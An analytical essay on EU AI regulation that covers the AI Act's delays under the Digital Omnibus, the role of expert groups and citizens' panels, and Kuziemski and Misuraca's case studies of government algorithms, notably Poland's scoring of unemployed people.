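The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package to loosen the EU's digital rules that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI part of the package took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the duties on recruitment and similar uses were due to begin. The AI part postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties on regulated products by 12 months.

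In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame delays on late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk category. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. The ban on sexual deepfakes, by contrast, tightens the rules.

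Critics of the Act are also dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Judged on output, the Act is still unfinished. Someone whose application is wrongly rejected by a recruitment program can't yet rely on the Act's oversight and data duties, more than seven years after the Ethics Guidelines recommended much the same. But ministers and an elected Parliament chose the latest delay, through the kind of procedure Kuziemski prefers to expert groups. Five American technology firms spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That doesn't show that their spending caused the delay, since the missing standards were a real problem.

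### Whether the guidelines delayed the law

Ethics didn't replace law in the EU, because there is now a law. Kuziemski could still be right that it held the law up.

The ethics guidelines came out in April 2019 and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but these dates don't show whether the guidelines delayed the law. They delayed it if officials were ready to legislate in 2018 and waited for the experts, but brought it forward if officials had no idea what a law should contain and the experts gave them a list. The guidelines may also have hardly affected the timing, if the proposal came when it did because Ursula von der Leyen, who had promised to propose a law, became Commission president in December 2019.

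There is a little evidence of what officials intended before the experts started work. At the first meeting, in June 2018, an official named "an appropriate ethical and legal framework" as one of three aims of the Commission's AI strategy. A member asked for legal protection of consumers to develop in parallel with the ethics, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover it. So officials had neither ruled out a law nor committed to one. Von der Leyen had made her promise by the time Kuziemski's column appeared, and his suggestion of indefinite inaction seems to have been out of date already.

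In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission traces the preparation of the law back to the AI HLEG. But officials have an interest in presenting three years of work as one plan, and the Act differs from the group's guidelines in more than its penalties. Mantelero (2025) criticises legislators for building the Act around risk without making AI-specific principles central to it. The guidelines probably supplied vocabulary and a list of topics, while much of the structure came from EU product safety law.

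The expert phase could also have delayed the law by at most 34 months, the time from the group's first meeting to the proposal. The main high-risk duties will apply about 80 months after the proposal, so even if the whole expert phase was wasted, which is unlikely, it accounts for less than a third of the total wait.

Elsewhere Kuziemski's fear may be better founded. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, observes that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and that the EU chose binding rules instead. (Smuha attended the AI HLEG's first meeting as a Commission official.)

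### Who is heard now

The EU still relies on experts now that the AI Act is law. A company that follows the official technical standards for high-risk AI is presumed to comply with the Act, so the committees that write those standards in practice largely decide how much testing is enough. As of October 2026 they had finished only one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

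*Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that 9% of the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from civil society, compared with 12% of the AI HLEG. Among the national experts working on AI standards, 56% in France and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests. Kuziemski's description of closed groups arguably fits these committees better than it fits the AI HLEG, because the committees' texts have legal effects and no parliament votes on them.

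The Act's scientific panel, which advises the regulators of general-purpose models, is a more encouraging case. The Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI providers and to publish their interests, which the AI HLEG's members didn't have to do. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties still warns, in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that industry could influence the panel, though it makes no finding about the people on it. It cites a 2024 court judgment in a case against the European Medicines Agency, and research comparing technology companies' funding of academics with that of tobacco companies.

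In the opinion piece *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) argues that ordinary citizens and small charities largely couldn't make use of the public consultations on the AI Act, but gives no figures on who responded. Grozdanovski and De Cooman analysed the consultations in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* and found that the Commission disregarded the evidence it had collected on several important points, including whether to write one law for all sectors or separate rules for each. Kuziemski's demand for context-specific rules concerns the same choice. If Grozdanovski and De Cooman are right, getting more people to respond wouldn't have helped much.

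### The citizens' panels

The EU has also consulted panels of randomly selected citizens. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two of these panels for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The Commission held one on virtual worlds in 2023, and the Belgian government brought 60 people to Brussels over three weekends in 2024 for one on AI. Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels served to build support for existing policy, which they call "citizenwashing".

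Some of what they saw is hard to defend. At the 2023 panel, an improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers alongside the experts' answers to citizens' questions. The organisers also showed a Renault promotional video without offering any critical view. In Belgium, none of the more than 40 experts came from the unions and digital rights groups that were criticising the AI Act at the time. When participants were more critical of AI than expected, the organisers changed the selection of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

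The recommendations were mild, and only one from the 2023 panel mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart take this as a sign of how the organisers framed the subject, but some citizens may just have wanted investment and jobs. Observing two panels also can't show what the same people would have said after a better briefing. The evidence about how the panels were run is much stronger than the evidence about how this affected the recommendations. The Belgian panel couldn't have influenced the AI Act, because negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, before the panel first met.

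Kuziemski wanted civil society groups to reopen conflicts over values, but the organisers of these panels left such groups out and steered participants towards consensus. Still, his call for public involvement is brief enough that an institution could claim to have answered it with panels like these.

### The case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that bringing more people into more decisions about AI is a mistake even when organisers do it properly. The philosopher makes five objections:

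- Wider participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing institutions.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, because popular decisions overlook things too.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

Kuziemski's main demand, that AI rules go through a democratic process, withstands all five objections because parliaments already exist. The objections apply to his further wish to include the people AI affects most. The last objection seems right about individual cases, since someone whom software wrongly flags for fraud needs an appeal more than a seat in a forum. The objection about resources is also fair, though public funding could help people without paid staff take part.

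The objection that outside participation duplicates the work of elected representatives is weaker in the EU. Parliament voted on the AI Act, but it doesn't choose the experts who advise the Commission beforehand or those who write the standards afterwards, so outside participation would add something at those stages.

Himmelreich instead proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For the AI HLEG, that could have meant publishing members' interests and giving reasons for each appointment. Both would have improved the procedure, but civil society would still have had six of the fifty seats.

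## Governments that both regulate and use AI

In the 2020 column, Kuziemski mentions only briefly that governments short of money are drawn to algorithms. In *AI governance in the public sector*, published a few months later, Kuziemski and Misuraca build an argument on this point. They describe a "tragic double bind" between protecting people from algorithms and using algorithms to save effort. A ministry that relies on software has a reason to regulate such software leniently, so its neutrality as a regulator is in doubt.

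Van Noordt et al. cite the article when they observe that policymakers mostly treat the public sector as a facilitator or regulator of other people's AI and pay far less attention to government as a user.

### Three cases of control

According to *Les effets de l'IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*, Université Laval's summary of the article, Kuziemski and Misuraca analysed documents and regulations, held semi-structured interviews (prepared questions, with room to depart from them) and wrote three case studies. The summary lists officials, managers of public services, public-sector entrepreneurs and academics as interviewees, but not the immigrants or unemployed people whom the software sorted.

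They conclude that even a minor use of AI can become an instrument for controlling citizens, in a different way in each country:

- In Canada, software for immigration control helps the state decide who belongs to the political community.
- In Poland, job centres ranked unemployed people by whether they were a "good investment".
- In Finland, personalised public services become a way to centralise sensitive data about citizens.

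Later research on Canada mostly supports them. In *Revisiting ‘who gets in’*, Bélanger and Bergevin-Estable (2025) studied Chinook, a tool that Canadian visa officers have used since 2018 to process applications for temporary stays. They conclude from more than 17,000 pages of internal documents that Chinook changes who exercises judgement, when and on what information, although the government says that its new software doesn't change how officers decide. A government that uses a tool has an interest in describing it as neutral, and the applicants whom officers refuse can't vote in Canada. But the researchers also cite fieldwork from 2010–12 in which visa officers already worked under quotas and time pressure, so hurried decisions didn't begin with Chinook.

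In the Finnish case, AuroraAI, a programme led by the finance ministry, was meant to detect "life events" such as retirement or the loss of a job and suggest suitable services. This would require the state to combine data held by separate agencies. According to Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Finland*, the national AI programme's final report called the existing law on combining such data "very challenging" and proposed developing the rules flexibly and running trials with citizens who consented. This is probably the clearest example of the double bind in the three cases, since a government that wanted to use a tool found privacy law an obstacle and looked for ways to adapt it. But AuroraAI's results for citizens were still conceptual in 2020, so the case can't show that anyone came under more control.

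Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi also report that when the Finnish government proposed letting the immigration service automate some decisions, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected, partly because it was unclear how officials would remain responsible for the legality of their actions. A parliamentary committee doesn't share a ministry's interest in getting its software approved, a difference that the phrase "double bind" obscures by making government sound like a single actor.

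### How Poland scored the unemployed

Poland offers the most evidence because outsiders eventually obtained the scoring formula. From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The labour ministry kept the scoring secret, arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their results. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog organisation, sued for access and won in 2016.

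The questionnaire had 24 items. The software filled in eight from the job centre's records, and a clerk supplied the other sixteen after an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the ministry considered a person harder to employ. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, list the scores, including these:

| Answer or characteristic | Points |
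|---|---|
| Lower-secondary education or less | 8 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Serious disability | 5 |
| Lives in a village far from the labour market | 5 |
| Female | 1 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find them work | 7 |
| Not prepared to do anything to improve their chances | 8 |
| Can't say when they could start work | 8 |

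A score above 22 put a person in profile II, and a score above 59 put them in profile III. A 55-year-old woman with little schooling, a serious disability and two years out of work in a remote village had 30 points before anyone asked about her attitude. Four answers that suggested a lack of motivation, at 8 points each, would have raised her score to 62 and put her in profile III.

Clerks asked people about their attitudes without showing them the possible answers. One question was what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work. The ministry counted willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although Polish labour law is supposed to protect workers from that.

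HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, gives the share of people in each profile:

- *Profile I* (2%) was for the people judged most employable, who mainly got help with finding vacancies.
- *Profile II* (65%) gave access to the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs.
- *Profile III* (33%) was for the people judged least employable. They could join only special programmes, which job centres rarely ran, or outsourced services, which were scarce.

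Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that profile III cut off 300,000 to 400,000 people a year from most help. Its one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work. The general conclusion about controlling citizens fits these people rather badly, because the result for them was closer to neglect. The "good investment" description is more accurate. Job centres with better employment results received extra money, some of it for staff bonuses, and one manager described telling staff to offer training to motivated people from profile I because they would raise the figures.

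### Clerks, courts and the end of profiling

The clerk formally made the final decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that clerks changed only 0.58% of profiles in early ministry data. To change a profile, a clerk had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Clerks also had very little time, as the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes and each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

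Clerks could also influence the other 99% of cases, because they chose how to put the questions, which ones to skip and which box came closest to what they had heard. The 22 possible answers about obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so some clerks ticked "too much competition" instead, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. The rate of formal changes doesn't include any of this. *How Context Matters*, another study of Polish job centres, finds that policy, the organisation of the workplace, professionalism and the technology itself all affect how well staff can oversee such a system. A legal right to overrule the software is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

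Unemployed people had no separate way to appeal against their profile. Poland's Ombudsman challenged this before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), which held in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) that the constitution didn't require a separate appeal. The court did strike down the provision on personal data, with effect after 12 months, because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out the types of data that job centres could collect. It also noted numerous other defects in profiling that it couldn't rule on for formal reasons.

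Parliament repealed the profiling rules in an act dated 26 April 2019 (Kancelaria Sejmu, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia i instytucjach rynku pracy*, 2019). Profiling ended that June, according to Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), which adds that it had become a routine exercise. By then the state audit office had also called the exclusion of profile III discriminatory. Public bodies did restrain the ministry, but they took five years and relied partly on a private watchdog. Kuziemski and Misuraca draw a similar lesson from Canada and Poland. Université Laval reports that they want civil society and universities to examine such systems when officials set the goals and buy the software, as well as when they use it.

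### Rules that officials put into the software

Legal scholars have often worried that programmers gain power when they turn vague legal language into exact instructions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the Polish formula with the law behind it, read the ministry's internal reports and interviewed twelve people who had worked on the formula or the legislation. They found large gaps between the law and the software, which they traced mainly to officials from the ministry and the job centres; a statistician joined late and had a narrow task.

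Under the statute, help should suit each person's needs, but the ministry had the formula adjusted to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 it changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling parliament or the public, although it had estimated in its own documents that this would affect hundreds of thousands of people. Before the reform, around 90% of the unemployed belonged to groups with priority for help, while fewer than 13 in 100 received any. Money was short and more funding was politically difficult, so the ministry used the formula to shrink the priority group.

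Most of this happened before there was a law to translate. Officials had a first version of the scoring in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law. One participant recalled doing some things "a bit in the dark" because the draft law was secret.

The shares HIIG reports, 2–65–33, are far from either target. Perhaps the pilot data were unrepresentative, or clerks' choices altered the results. Either way, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur probably overstate slightly how far the categories were mainly a product of decisions about money, since officials didn't get the division they wanted, although there is strong evidence that officials tried to get it and hid the attempt.

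Some officials who built the formula saw it as a way around social rights they disliked but couldn't change. They were using software to make policy without parliament, and their ministry also drafted the rules for that software. This makes the conflict of interest look worse than a "double bind", which suggests a government torn between two duties.

However, the Polish case undermines Kuziemski and Misuraca's explanation of the problem. In the abstract of *AI governance in the public sector*, they blame algorithms' intrinsic properties, which create side effects "that rule-based programming lacks", but the Polish formula was itself rule-based programming. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur say that Kuziemski and Misuraca mistook it for AI, and cite this as an example of the confusion caused by the ministry's secrecy. The article also uses "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "automated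 decision-making" as synonyms, according to Université Laval, which probably contributed to the mistake. The mistake persisted in 2024, when Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi described AI as making recommendations in Poland in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, although profiling had ended five years earlier.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Kuziemski's own column from the same year, in which he rejects AI exceptionalism. The Polish evidence supports the column on this point. Officials could have done much the same with a points table on paper, though the table would have been harder to hide. The obvious remedies are to put the criteria in a statute, publish the scoring and let people appeal, none of which is new.

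### What three cases can establish

Kuziemski and Misuraca chose their three cases, so the cases can show that a conflict of interest arises but not how often. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe a division of job seekers into three groups similar to Poland's, although only the Austrian system used a statistical model of people's job prospects. Canada is outside the EU, so its case provides little evidence of how EU institutions behave.

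A bigger gap is that the three cases don't test the claim about neutrality. Showing that using AI makes governments more lenient regulators would require comparing governments that use it heavily with ones that don't, or following one government's rules before and after it adopted the technology. The cases show governments treating their own systems leniently, which is a narrower finding than a general bias in favour of AI, including the AI that companies sell to the public.

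The European Commission paid for part of the work, and Université Laval notes that the article mentions no limitations. The funding seems a minor worry because the cases concern national governments and Kuziemski had publicly attacked the Commission's ethics guidelines a few months earlier. The main recommendation, a common framework for assessing the impact of AI in the public sector, suits an institution that writes common rules, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

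### Assessing impact before use

The proposed framework is partly about whether the technology works. Public services often have no market to show that a new product has failed, so officials mostly rely on interviews and surveys in which people report on their own projects. Kuziemski and Misuraca point to the Oslo Manual, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guide to collecting data on innovation, as a basis for better measures.

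Article 27 of the AI Act is narrower and more definite. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk AI, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. It has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how staff will oversee it
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

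The public body then sends the results to a regulator, but it doesn't have to show that the system achieves anything. Kuziemski and Misuraca's framework would presumably cover whether it does.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed it, along with other high-risk duties, until December 2027, and the 2024 text of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

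Article 27 might not have helped in Poland either. Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the profiling formula probably wouldn't have counted as AI. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions cover such software, but mainly when no person makes the final decision, and in Poland a clerk formally did. Even if Article 27 had applied, the local job centres would have had to make the assessment because they used the system, although the ministry set the target shares.

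Self-assessment also doesn't resolve the conflict of interest, because the regulator receives the results but doesn't have to approve them before the system goes into use. HIIG raises the possibility of prior approval by independent bodies that can evaluate risks to human rights. That would be slower and more expensive, but it addresses the double bind more directly than a common framework does, as long as the approving body doesn't answer to the ministry that wants the software.
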